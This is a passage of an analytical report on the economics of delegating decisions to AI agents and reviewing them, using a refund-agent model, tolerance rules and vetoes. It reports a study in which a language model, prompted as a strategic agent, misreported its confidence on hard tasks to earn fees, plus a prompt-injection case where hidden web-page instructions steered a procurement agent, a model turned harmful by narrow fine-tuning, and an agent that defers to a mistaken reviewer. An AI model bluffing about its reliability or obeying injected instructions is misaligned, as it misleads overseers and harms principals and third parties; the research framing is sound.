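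The model also has no reviewer, so whatever the agent chooses stands. Adding one would not rescue universal delegation unless she caught every harmful choice. Suppose everyone knows that the right refund for a dented kettle is half the price, and the only possible settlements are 0.5 and 0.8. An agent with a bias of 0.3 always pays 0.8. If a reviewer practises fresh review and catches 49% of these payments, the average loss is 0.0459. Authorisation with that same loss was worthwhile when the retailer could only guess at the right refund, but here the retailer would lose nothing by keeping the decision. (This is also an illustration worked out here.)

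For a limited set of decisions, the power to overrule an agent widens the range of agents a principal can accept. She can compare the joint results of the agent and the reviewer with her own. In Alice's first example, Bob's choices leave her only 0.08 worse off than if she decided alone, so a reviewer who corrected a modest share of his mistakes would make delegation worthwhile. The benefit is smaller if greater reach gives the agent options that nobody can reverse, and an agent that expects review may also choose differently.

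### An agent that gains from being used

A principal could try to learn from experience whether an agent is worth using. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chose between delegating and deciding for herself, and favoured whichever had worked better. She settled on the right choice as long as the payoffs did not vary too much. The researchers caution that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high. Trial and error also relies on the agent behaving the same way throughout, but an agent that benefits from being used has a reason to influence what the principal learns.

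Arghal and colleagues model such an agent in their Confidence Game. The agent doesn't prefer any particular outcome, such as a generous refund, and earns its fee whether or not the task succeeds. In the main experiment, a finished task was worth 1 to the user, who is the principal. Doing it herself took 0.5 in effort and the agent's fee was 0.1, so she should delegate only if the chance of success exceeded 60%. Every task was either easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The user would want to delegate only the easy tasks, but only the agent knew which they were.

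In a two-round game, the agent reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report truthfully, while strategic ones report whatever earns them more. Agents also differ in ability, which here means how often they face easy tasks. The user does not know which type of agent she has. She sees whether a task succeeded only if she delegated it, so an agent that reports low confidence and loses the job also hides its likely failure.

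Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents will not report honestly in equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent told the truth, she would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. Strategic agents would therefore bluff, and the user's belief would be wrong.

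Concern for its reputation restrains the agent only partly. In the last round it has no future fees to protect, so it always claims high confidence if that can win it the job. In the first round, a good reputation can give it more freedom to mislead. It bluffs on every hard task if the user would still trust it after a failure, but on only some if one failure would lose her trust and the next fee matters enough.

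The power to override makes delegation safer for the user but doesn't remove the agent's incentive to bluff. Suppose, as this report's own illustration, that she can catch 49% of failures in time to do the task herself with the usual effort. The threshold for delegating then falls from 60% to 47%. Hard tasks are still far below that threshold, and the agent keeps its fee even when she redoes the work. Cancelling the fee after an override would reduce the gain from bluffing.

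### How a language model played the game

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's 2025 language model. They gave it the payoffs, its true chance of success and the user's current beliefs about its honesty and ability. They also told it that it was a strategic agent of high ability and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. Before choosing a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each option in each round. The researchers tested 25 combinations of user beliefs, each with four weightings of the current fee against the next one, for a total of 100 situations. They asked about each kind of task 20 times in each situation and received 3,999 valid answers. Instead of human users, the study used a formula for how a rational user would respond.

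The model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. It bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in situations where the theory predicts that it should bluff on all of them. This seems to be because it misjudged the user. When she was certain to accept a confident report, it put the probability at 68% on average. When its own estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. Its failure to bluff more often is therefore weak evidence that it was reluctant to mislead.

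The 68% loss of the gains from delegation is for a user who takes the agents' reports at face value, averaged over situations in which her beliefs about the mix of agents are correct. Arghal and colleagues also calculated that if every agent is strategic, the user is worse off than without an agent unless more than 64% of agents are able. A larger share of able agents reduces the harm from dishonest reports, but even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of what honest agents would have given her.

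These calculations assume that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which the researchers did not test. They also assume that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, but in a test of 20 of the situations with a different prompt, the less able agent bluffed 11 percentage points less often. The calculated loss is therefore probably somewhat too high.

In a separate test, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. The researchers asked each question once on its own and once as part of the game. Playing the game raised the model's average stated confidence from 82% to 86%, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. When its stated confidence was at least 90%, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time within it. The researchers could not explain the drop in accuracy, so some of the increase in overconfidence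 may not be strategic.

A test on one model can show that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. The main experiment shows that a language model with accurate information about its chances will misreport them when a prompt gives it a reason to and calls it strategic. It does not show that companies' products have such a motive. Arghal and colleagues argue that such a motive can arise without anyone designing it, because training on human feedback can produce manipulation and flattery, but their experiment could not test this because the prompt supplied the motive. The 56% bluffing rate also comes from a single prompt, and it was the lowest rate among five versions with the same payoffs, the highest being 86%.

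### Whether present AI agents have stable preferences

The models in this section apply only if the agent's preferences, or at least its behaviour, stay the same from one decision to the next. Evidence on whether current AI systems meet this condition is mixed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) in which language models behaved much as expected utility theory predicts. They also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences that developers can steer. Hadfield and Koh consider the evidence insufficient even for the language models of that time and warn that later generations may differ.

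The Confidence Game experiments suggest how both findings could be true. With the prompt that produced the 56% figure, the model's choices were highly consistent with the payoffs it had just stated. But the factors that influenced its choices depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked only for a report, the model bluffed more as the current fee became more important, while the user's trust in its honesty made almost no difference. When they also asked it to predict the user's response, the effect of the fee almost disappeared, and the bluffing rate rose by 41 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels of trust. A principal who inferred the model's preferences from its behaviour under one of these prompts would have made poor predictions about its behaviour under the other.

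Further training can also change an agent's behaviour well outside the area it was meant to affect. Hadfield and Koh point to work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write insecure code. After this training, the model suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before. A retailer that measured its refund agent's bias before an update would need to measure it again afterwards, including on claims that the update was not supposed to affect.

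A bias that varies between cases increases the loss for the same reason as an uncertain one. In an example constructed for this report, the refund agent has a bias of 0.1 when customers complain politely and 0.4 when they are angry, and both kinds of complaint are equally common. A constant bias of 0.25, the average of the two, would be small enough for the retailer to give the agent final authority. The varying bias instead produces a loss of 0.085, slightly worse than if the retailer kept the decision. If the retailer can tell the two kinds of complaint apart, it can authorise the agent to decide the polite ones and decide the angry ones itself.

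## What authorisation costs

In the refund example, authorising an agent with a bias of 0.3 under fresh review is worthwhile if *k* is below 0.0374, or about £1.50 a claim. To check this, the retailer has to work out which costs belong in *k*. Some costs arise once and others on every claim, and some fall on people other than the retailer.

| Cost | Fixed or per decision | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
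| Setting up and testing the agent | Fixed, but recurs after major updates | The principal |
| Reviewing decisions | Per decision reviewed | The principal pays the wages, and the reviewer makes the effort |
| Delay | Per decision, and rises steeply with workload | Mostly the customer |
| Harm before a reversal | Per wrong decision | The principal, the customer or a third party |
| Liability | Per harmful decision, though insurance makes it partly fixed | Whoever the law or a contract names |
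| Lost effort and skill | Builds up over many decisions | Staff, later the principal, and sometimes other organisations |

When someone else bears a cost, the principal has little reason to count it. A retailer that ignores the harm to its customers will authorise too much, while one that ignores how long they wait for its staff will authorise too little. (The refund figures below are illustrations worked out here, not published results.)

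### Setting up the agent and reviewing its decisions

Suppose the retailer spends £100,000 on setting up and testing its agent. With 1,000 claims a day, that comes to 27p a claim over the first year. A shop with 20 claims a day would pay £13.70 a claim, far above the limit of £1.50. When the retailer later decides whether to keep using the agent, it should ignore the money already spent but count the cost of retesting after each update.

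*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) suggests a ceiling on spending on controls, based on Gordon and Loeb (2002), who found that under broad assumptions an organisation should spend at most 37% of an expected loss on protecting against it. An agent with a bias of 0.3 and final authority loses the retailer 0.09, or £3.60, per claim, so the ceiling would be about £1.32 per claim. The result comes from information security, and applying it here assumes that controls on agents have similarly diminishing returns.

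The cost of review depends on how many decisions the reviewer reads and how long each one takes. If she needs three minutes per claim and earns £20 an hour, each reading costs £1. If she always finds the right refund when she reads a claim, a detection rate of 49% means reading 49% of claims. Review then costs an average of 49p per claim, about a third of what the retailer can afford. Each reading saves £3.60 on average if the agent's bias is 0.3, but only 40p if it is 0.1. At £1 per reading, the retailer should pay for review only if the bias is above 0.158.

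*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When people checked only the errors that an AI system flagged, raising the time per flag from 2.5 to 10 minutes quadrupled the cost without correcting any more errors. Adding AI flags to ordinary risk-based checks still saved a lot of money in the simulation. Where both approaches met the error target, ordinary checks alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combination when each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much when each took 10 minutes.

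*The End of Code Review* (2026) puts code review at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. It argues that human review no longer justifies this time, because AI agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. But having fewer defects is not enough to show that, since the ones that remain could be the most expensive.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when to send an item to a human, based on the cost of an error as well as how likely one is. If review costs *c*, an error costs *L* and a proportion *r* of items are still wrong after review, then review is worthwhile when the item's chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. Suppose review costs £1 and leaves 5% of items wrong. If an error costs £20, any item less than 90% likely to be right is worth reviewing. If an error costs £4, the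 threshold falls to 70%, and if it costs £1, no item is worth reviewing.

Meeting a quality target can require far more review than an organisation expects. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in what she reads, and the target is 80% accuracy. She must read at least 85% of the agent's output to meet it. By the same calculation, she would have to read 77% of claims to raise a refund agent's accuracy from 90% to 95%. Reading 5% of them would raise it only to 90.3%.

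### How many decisions to review

Darapaneni and colleagues also model how much of an agent's work should go unreviewed. Let *a* be the share of actions that the agent takes without human review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors can spread through later actions that nobody checks either, so the harm rises with *a* at a rate set by β. The expected cost per action is:

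*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

Raising *a* slightly saves review at a rate of *c* and adds harm at a rate of *h* + 2β*ha*. The cost is lowest when the two are equal:

*a** = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*)

This applies only if the result is between 0 and 1. If *h* is at least as large as *c*, the principal should have every action reviewed. If *c* is at least *h*(1 + 2β), she should have none reviewed. When β is zero, the cost changes at a constant rate, so the best choice is to review everything if *h* is larger and nothing if *c* is larger.

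The book's examples use β = 1.5. When harm is a third of the review cost, the book gives an optimum of 0.78, but the formula gives 0.67, so the principal should have a third of actions reviewed rather than about a fifth. (An optimum of 0.78 would require harm of 0.3 times the review cost.) When harm is 0.8 times the review cost, the optimum is 0.08, which matches the book. The book also concludes that full autonomy is never optimal when errors spread, but in this model it is optimal when harm is a quarter of the review cost or less.

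The best policy may save little compared with the better of two simple ones, reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. When harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy costs 0.78 times as much as reviewing everything, and reviewing nothing costs 0.83 times as much. When harm is 0.8 times the review cost, the best policy saves less than 1% compared with reviewing everything.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. The model also assumes that review removes all the harm. If a reviewer catches only 49% of harmful actions and errors don't spread, the harm has to be about twice the review cost before review is worthwhile.

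### Delay

An agent can reduce the average time staff spend on a claim and still make customers wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain this with a standard result from queueing theory. If λ is the rate at which tasks arrive and *T* the human time each one takes, the average wait is λE[*T*²]/(2(1 − λE[*T*])). Because the formula squares the handling times, a few very long tasks can lengthen the average wait more than many short ones reduce it.

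Suppose claims arrive at random, five an hour on average, and one employee spends six minutes on each. The average wait is three minutes. If an AI agent drafts the settlements, she needs two minutes to review each claim, but she misses an error in 5% of claims and later spends an hour fixing each one. Her average time per claim falls to five minutes, but the average wait rises to 14 minutes.

An agent helps more when staff are close to their limit. At 9.8 claims an hour, the average wait is 147 minutes without the agent and 87 with it. When staff cannot keep up at all, the agent clears the backlog only if it handles a large enough share of claims and staff can review and correct its work faster than they could process the claims by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a longer queue gives reviewers a good reason to check less.

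Their model fits prior approval best. Under reversible authority, a backlog delays corrections instead of decisions.

### Harm that an override cannot undo

In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a manufacturer's procurement agent may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable. The agent follows them and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the manufacturer overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. A weekly review would have stopped the agent after roughly ten orders, but the manufacturer would have paid for more reviews.

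An override might stop the next order without recovering the money already spent. Let *s* be the share of the loss that remains after an override. In the refund example, an override then leaves a loss of *sb*² instead of zero, so the expected loss under fresh review becomes:

*b*²(1 − *q*(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to an agent with a bias of 0.3 and a reviewer with a detection rate of 49%.

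| Share of the loss that remains (*s*) | Expected loss | Authorise if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0459 | 0.0374 |
| 0.25 | 0.0569 | 0.0264 |
| 0.5 | 0.0680 | 0.0154 |
| 0.75 | 0.0790 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 0.0900 | never |

If half the loss remains, the retailer can afford only 0.0154 per claim for authorisation, or about 62p. If *s* is above 0.85, authorisation isn't worthwhile even if it's free. At *s* = 1, the loss is the same as under final authority.

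Finding more errors can't fully make up for finding them late. A reviewer who found every error but could undo only half of each would leave a loss of 0.045, about the same as one who found 49% of errors and could undo them completely. Halving *s* from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the loss as much as raising the detection rate from 49% to 73.5%. A retailer might halve *s* by holding large refunds for a day before sending the money, although honest customers would then have to wait.

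### Liability and costs that fall on others

The procurement agent's orders also cost the rival vendor sales and, if the goods were essential for safety, could endanger the manufacturer's workers. Neither the vendor nor the workers agreed to let the agent place orders. Making the manufacturer liable would give it a reason to consider these harms, but only if someone can trace them to their cause. Darapaneni and colleagues attribute the bad orders to several causes: the vendor's page, the system that retrieved it, the model, the agent's authority to order and the long gap between reviews. They argue that no liability rule can work without a record linking each action to its causes. Their risk assessment template also includes a question, to be answered in advance, about whether the provider, the deployer, the reviewer or a vendor will be responsible for an action outside the agent's authority.

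Compensation is not an extra cost if the principal has already counted the harm. A retailer that includes a customer's £20 loss in its calculation shouldn't also add the £20 it pays the customer in compensation, though it should add legal fees and fines.

Some laws require human review whatever it costs. Darapaneni and colleagues count Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among them for decisions with legal effects on a person. For such decisions, the cost of complying includes the savings the organisation would have made by giving the AI system more autonomy.

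Checking an AI system's work can also be worthwhile for an organisation but not for the person who has to do it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker and the institution may value success, failure and the effort of checking differently. Suppose a check takes £1 worth of a reviewer's effort and saves the retailer £3.60, but makes only a 50p difference to her pay. The retailer would want her to make the check, but she would be better off skipping it.

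### Why people learn less when the AI decides

The detection rate may fall when a principal authorises an agent. Athey and colleagues show why by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model so that an AI system investigates in place of the principal. The principal and a human worker each have a favourite project, worth 1 to whoever prefers it. The worker's favourite is worth α to the principal, and the principal's favourite is worth β to the worker.

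The AI learns which project is best for the principal with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The worker learns about the projects with probability *e*, which rises with his effort. The principal first gives the final decision to either the AI or the worker, and then the worker decides how hard to try. If the AI decides, the worker's knowledge matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so the principal's expected payoff is *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α. If the worker decides, he chooses his own favourite when he is informed and otherwise follows the AI, so the principal's expected payoff is *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*.

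A little extra knowledge is worth 1 − *E* to the worker if the AI decides, and 1 − *E*β if he does. He therefore tries at least as hard when he has authority. Under either arrangement, he makes less effort as the AI improves. If *E* is at least as large as α, the AI should decide however hard the worker would have tried. If *E* is smaller, the AI should decide only when (1 − *E*)/(1 − *E*/α) is at least as large as the ratio of his effort under his own authority to his effort under the AI's. (The working paper inverts this ratio in one example and so wrongly implies that the AI should always decide when effort has a quadratic cost.)

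The next table is this report's own illustration, calculated from these formulas with α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and a cost of effort of *e*²/2.

| AI's chance of learning (*E*) | Worker's chance if the AI decides | Principal's payoff if the AI decides | Worker's chance if he decides | Principal's payoff if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
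| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.625 | 0.781 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.908 | 0.55 | 0.845 |

The principal is worse off with an AI that learns the answer half the time than with no AI, whoever decides. She may therefore prefer a less reliable AI than the best one available. When *E* is 0.9, she should let the AI decide. The example puts weak AI systems at a disadvantage because it assumes that the worker always learns the answer when he has no AI.

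She may even prefer a biased AI. Suppose the worker keeps authority and *E* is 0.5, but half of the AI's recommendations are for a project worth 0.8 to her and nothing to him. He then tries harder to avoid depending on the AI, and her payoff rises from 0.725 to 0.756. Athey and colleagues call such a system an "antagonistic AI". In this case, though, she would do even better without AI.

The same effect would make authorisation less attractive in the refund example. If authorising the agent with a bias of 0.3 reduced the reviewer's detection rate from 49% to 20%, the loss would rise from 0.0459 to 0.072. The highest worthwhile *k* would fall from 0.0374 to 0.0113.

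Athey and colleagues leave out pay, which an employer could use to encourage effort. However, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose a check takes £1 worth of effort and catches every error. To make checking worthwhile, the worker needs a bonus of at least £10 per correct result if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least £100 if it's wrong 1% of the time. Paying for evidence of the check itself would avoid this problem if the employer can verify it.

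### Evidence on lost effort and skill

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the effect on effort with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications. He randomly assigned them either no AI recommendations or recommendations of varying quality, and told them how good the AI was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the weaker one. The difference came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

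Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson. On his reading of the results, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with a 75%-accurate AI, and 74.4% with an 85%-accurate one. The recruiters with the better AI would therefore have done best to follow it every time. Collins doubts that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more confident that the differences in time and effort would. The experiment is better evidence that people try less hard when the AI is better than that an employer should choose a worse AI. It also tested advice rather than authorisation, because the recruiters still made the decisions.

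Lost skill takes longer to appear. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models how AI assistance, effort and skill affect one another, and finds conditions under which more assistance first raises long-run welfare and then lowers it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models students who can let an AI write their essays, and counts the knowledge they give up as part of the cost of delegating. A student may sensibly accept a worse essay to save time, but he also bears the loss of knowledge. A retailer may not notice that its staff have forgotten how to assess claims until it needs them to take over from the agent.

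Some of the loss may spread beyond the organisation. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) proposes a theory in which people's effort improves their own decisions and also adds to a shared stock of knowledge. In this theory, accurate AI replaces only the benefit to their own decisions, so people make less effort and the shared stock shrinks. No single principal has much reason to prevent this, since most of the loss falls on others.

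### When the saved effort is worth more

Reducing human effort is also one of the main reasons to use an agent. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which AI advice makes a doctor's decisions worse but leaves her better off overall. The patient has a 10% chance of a severe condition, for which treatment is worth 3, and a 30% chance of a mild one, for which it is worth 1. In the remaining 60% of cases, treatment would do harm and is worth −3. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, but the effort of investigating subtracts 0.244, leaving 0.120.

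An AI system then tells her for certain whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. Otherwise, she neither treats nor investigates further. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6% to 0.300 because she no longer finds the mild cases that treatment would help. But she spends nothing on investigation, so the net value rises by 0.180.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, AI advice cannot make decisions worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, such as a valid or an invalid claim. With three or more states, it can make decisions worse, and under some measures of the cost of information it also lowers the net value. In the medical example, the doctor saves effort while the patients with mild conditions go untreated. Counting this as a gain assumes that her time and their health are interchangeable.

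For the retailer, saved staff time reduces *k* and can make it negative. If staff who kept the decision could find the right refund 49% of the time, as the reviewer can, authorising the agent with a bias of 0.3 would increase the loss by 0.0034, or 14p a claim. That is about 25 seconds of staff time at £20 an hour. Authorisation is worthwhile if the agent saves more than that per claim, after set-up and review costs, and the retailer can use the saved time or stop paying for it.

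## The deference rule: when a reviewer should let a decision stand

Most of the retailer's calculations so far have been for fresh review, in which the reviewer replaces the agent's refund whenever she finds a better one. She could instead let some refunds she disagrees with stand. This change to the deference rule can make authorisation worthwhile without a better-aligned agent or a better-informed reviewer.

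Under fresh review, the reviewer does not defer to the agent. A reviewer with a tolerance, *t*, lets errors up to that size stand and corrects larger ones in full. An evidence gate lets her override a decision only if she can cite a breach that someone else could verify, such as a refund above a written limit. Under full deference she lets every decision stand, so the agent has final authority in practice, although she keeps the right to reverse its decisions.

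The table applies the rules to a dented kettle. The reviewer has found that the right refund is half the price, and the retailer's policy requires a photograph of the damage. (The refund figures in this section are illustrations worked out for this report, not published results.)

| Agent's decision | Fresh review | Tolerance of 0.09 | Evidence gate | Full deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.55, photograph on file | Overruled | Stands | Stands | Stands |
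| Pays 0.8, photograph on file | Overruled | Overruled | Stands | Stands |
| Pays 0.55, no photograph | Overruled | Stands | Overruled | Stands |

A reviewer can apply a tolerance only if she knows the right refund, because she has to measure how far the agent's refund was from it. With a gate, she only needs to know whether the agent broke a rule. Software can often check this on every claim, and when it does, a gate that enforces a maximum refund works like the cap described earlier.

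Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful override reverses a decision that was better than its replacement, and a missed override leaves a bad decision standing. If the agent behaved the same way under every rule, more deference would mean fewer wrongful overrides and more missed ones. In the running example, the reviewer is always right when she finds an answer, so she never makes a wrongful override, and the case for deference depends entirely on how the agent responds to it.

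### How tolerance restrains the agent

Suppose the agent's own loss is the squared distance between the refund the customer ends up with and the one the agent prefers, θ + *b*. The agent knows the reviewer's rule but not which claims she will get to the bottom of. Under a tolerance of *t*, it has two sensible choices:

- It can pay θ + *t*. The reviewer will leave this in place even if she finds θ, so the agent's loss is (*b* − *t*)² for certain.
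- It can pay θ + *b*. If the reviewer finds nothing, the agent gets exactly what it wants. If she finds θ, which happens with probability *q*, she pays θ instead and the agent loses *b*². Its expected loss is *qb*².

Anything between the two carries the same risk of reversal as θ + *b* and is worth less to the agent. It therefore stays within the tolerance if:

(*b* − *t*)² < *qb*², or equivalently *t* > *b*(1 − √*q*)

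With a bias of 0.3 and a detection rate of 49%, the smallest tolerance that works is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.09. The agent then overpays every claim by 0.09 instead of 0.3, and the retailer's loss is 0.09², or 0.0081, compared with 0.0459 under fresh review. The highest worthwhile authorisation cost doubles from 0.0374 (about £1.50 a claim) to 0.0752 (about £3).

Tolerance works because it lets the agent keep a small overpayment, which it would lose by trying for a larger one. Under fresh review, the reviewer reverses small overpayments as readily as large ones, so the agent gains nothing by holding back.

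| Tolerance *t* | Agent overpays by | Retailer's loss | Authorise if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh review) | 0.3 | 0.0459 | 0.0374 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0459 | 0.0374 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.0752 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0608 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0433 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |
| 0.3 (full deference) | 0.3 | 0.0900 | never |

A tolerance of 0.05 is too small to change what the agent does, so the results are the same as under fresh review. Above 0.09, each increase lets the agent overpay by more, and beyond 0.214 the retailer would be better off with fresh review. At exactly 0.09 the agent is indifferent between its two choices, so a prudent retailer would allow slightly more. A tolerance of 0.1 raises the retailer's loss only to 0.01. The agent gains too, since its own loss falls from 0.0441 under fresh review to 0.04.

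In this model, some tolerance beats none unless the reviewer finds every error or no errors. If the reviewer's detection rate is *q*, the loss at the smallest tolerance that works is (1 − √*q*)/(1 + √*q*) times the loss under fresh review. This fraction is below one for any *q* between 0 and 1, and it is 18% when *q* is 0.49.

### Setting the tolerance

A busy reviewer needs to tolerate larger errors because the risk of detection does less to deter the agent. The retailer's reviewer who reads 50 claims in 1,000 detects at most 5% of errors, so under fresh review, authorising the agent was not worthwhile even at no cost. With a tolerance of 0.233, the same reviewer keeps the loss to 0.0543, and authorisation is worthwhile at any cost below 0.0291, or about £1.16 a claim.

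The right tolerance also depends on the agent's bias, which the retailer may not know. A tolerance of 0.09 has no effect on an agent whose bias is above 0.3, because that agent would rather risk being overruled than stay within the tolerance. For an agent whose bias is below 0.126, the tolerance is worse than fresh review, because the reviewer leaves in place errors that she could have corrected without making the agent less restrained. A retailer that is confident its agent is nearly unbiased should prefer fresh review.

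Tolerance still protects well against uncertainty about the agent's bias. Suppose the retailer knows only that the bias is at most 0.4. Under fresh review, a retailer planning for the worst case would authorise the agent only if *k* was below 0.0017. A tolerance of 0.12 is enough to restrain an agent with a bias of 0.4, and an agent with a smaller bias also deviates by no more than 0.12. The loss is therefore at most 0.0144, and the retailer can authorise the agent at any cost below 0.0689.

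When reversal recovers only part of the loss, the reviewer has to tolerate more. If half the loss from an overpayment remains after a reversal, the customer keeps about 71% of the extra money, and the agent has less reason to avoid being caught. The smallest tolerance that works rises from 0.09 to 0.238, and the loss is 0.0569, still below the 0.0680 under fresh review.

This works only if the agent understands the rule and responds to it. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested badly misjudged how its user would respond, and a refund agent might misjudge its reviewer in the same way. If it estimated that she found the right answer 36% of the time instead of 49%, a tolerance of 0.09 would no longer restrain it, and the loss would return to 0.0459. A tolerance of 0.12 would allow for that mistake. The reviewer must also leave in place errors that she has seen and could correct,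 which she may find hard.

### An agent that dislikes being overruled

An agent might dislike being overruled for its own sake, beyond its dislike of the refund that results. A developer could create such a dislike by counting every reversal as a failure during training. Let *p* be the extra loss the agent suffers each time the reviewer overrules it. It now stays within the tolerance if:

(*b* − *t*)² < *q*(*b*² + *p*)

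With a penalty of 0.03, the smallest tolerance that restrains the agent in the running example falls from 0.09 to 0.058. If the penalty is above *b*²(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 0.0937 here, the agent pays exactly the right refund even under fresh review, so the retailer loses nothing and tolerance is unnecessary. A reviewer who finds only 5% of errors would need a penalty of 1.71, 19 times the agent's loss from the reversed refund itself.

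But such an agent tries to match the reviewer's opinion, which may be wrong. Suppose a cracked kettle is unsafe and deserves a refund of 0.8, but the reviewer takes the crack for a scratch and would pay 0.5. Even an unbiased agent will pay 0.5 if its penalty is above 0.0937, and the retailer then loses 0.09 on the claim. If the agent had paid 0.8 and the reviewer had overruled it 49% of the time, the average loss would have been 0.0441. The same penalty that stops a biased agent from overpaying by 0.3 also makes an unbiased agent go along with any reviewer's mistake of up to 0.3.

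The retailer might not notice, because its records would show almost no corrections by the reviewer, just as they would if the agent were always right.

Tolerance without the penalty does not cause this problem. An unbiased agent that faces no penalty for being overruled has the same loss as the retailer, so it moves towards the reviewer's mistaken figure only when that loses the retailer less than risking a reversal would. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, it would pay 0.6 for the cracked kettle, at a loss of 0.04.

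### Vetoes and default decisions

A reviewer with a veto can reject the agent's choice but cannot substitute her own, so a rejection leads to a default that the principal set beforehand. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov 2004; journal version 2008) analyses this arrangement in the same setting as the refund example and shows that a principal with a well-chosen default can do as well as one who commits in advance to a list of permitted decisions.

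For an agent with a bias of 0.3, the best default is a refund of 0.7. The agent then proposes what it would have paid under a cap of 0.7. The retailer approves all these proposals and would veto anything higher, so the loss is 0.054, the same as under the cap.

The retailer doesn't have to promise to approve the agent's proposals. When the agent proposes 0.5, the retailer can work out that the right refund is 0.2, but a veto would make it pay 0.7, which is further from 0.2 than the proposal is. With a more moderate default, the retailer would be tempted to veto proposals that it should accept. The best default is more extreme when the agent's bias is smaller, and for a bias of 0.1 it is 0.9.

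Mylovanov also considers a principal who can choose among several replacements. Suppose the retailer could replace a proposal with either 0.7 or 0.4. If the agent proposes 0.6, the retailer can infer that the right refund is 0.3 and would rather pay 0.4. The agent expects this and stops making proposals that reveal what it knows. The principal overrules too often, and both sides end up worse off than if the extreme default were her only replacement. Efficient outcomes require her to have almost no discretion once she has seen the proposal.

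Mylovanov's principal defers for a different reason from the refund reviewer in the tolerance example. The principal learns about the right decision only from the agent's proposal, and the proposal would stop being informative if the principal used it against the agent. The refund reviewer finds the right answer herself, but she defers because this persuades the agent to be more moderate on the claims where she will find nothing.

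The choice of default also helps to explain why economists have disagreed about vetoes. As Mylovanov restates Dessein's result, final authority beats a veto with default *d* if the agent's bias *b* is at most (1 − *d*)/3. If a veto leaves the customer with nothing (*d* = 0), the limit is 0.333, so the retailer does better to give an agent with a bias of 0.3 final authority than to keep a veto, though it would do better still by making the decision itself. If the default is half the price (*d* = 0.5), the limit falls to 0.167, and the retailer does better with a veto over this agent, provided it is not too averse to large errors. If the default is at least 1 − *b*, a veto beats final authority however averse to large errors the retailer is.

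Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* favours the veto because an agent may drop a poor proposal for fear that it will be vetoed. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study an agent that wants the same thing whatever the facts are. A refund agent that always wanted to pay as much as possible would be an example. They find that a veto is the best arrangement if the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of departing from the status quo.

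A retailer could hardly tell its reviewer that rejecting an excessive refund means paying 70% of the price, even if the agent would then never propose one. Another difficulty, which Mylovanov acknowledges, is that the same veto rule can usually lead to several stable patterns of behaviour, and the good one arises only if both sides expect it.

### Accepting anything good enough

Many decisions have no single right answer for a reviewer to check against. An agent dealing with an angry customer may consider a replacement, a repair and a voucher, then propose whichever it prefers. The reviewer sees the proposal but not the options the agent rejected. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that the reviewer can do reasonably well by accepting any proposal above a fixed standard.

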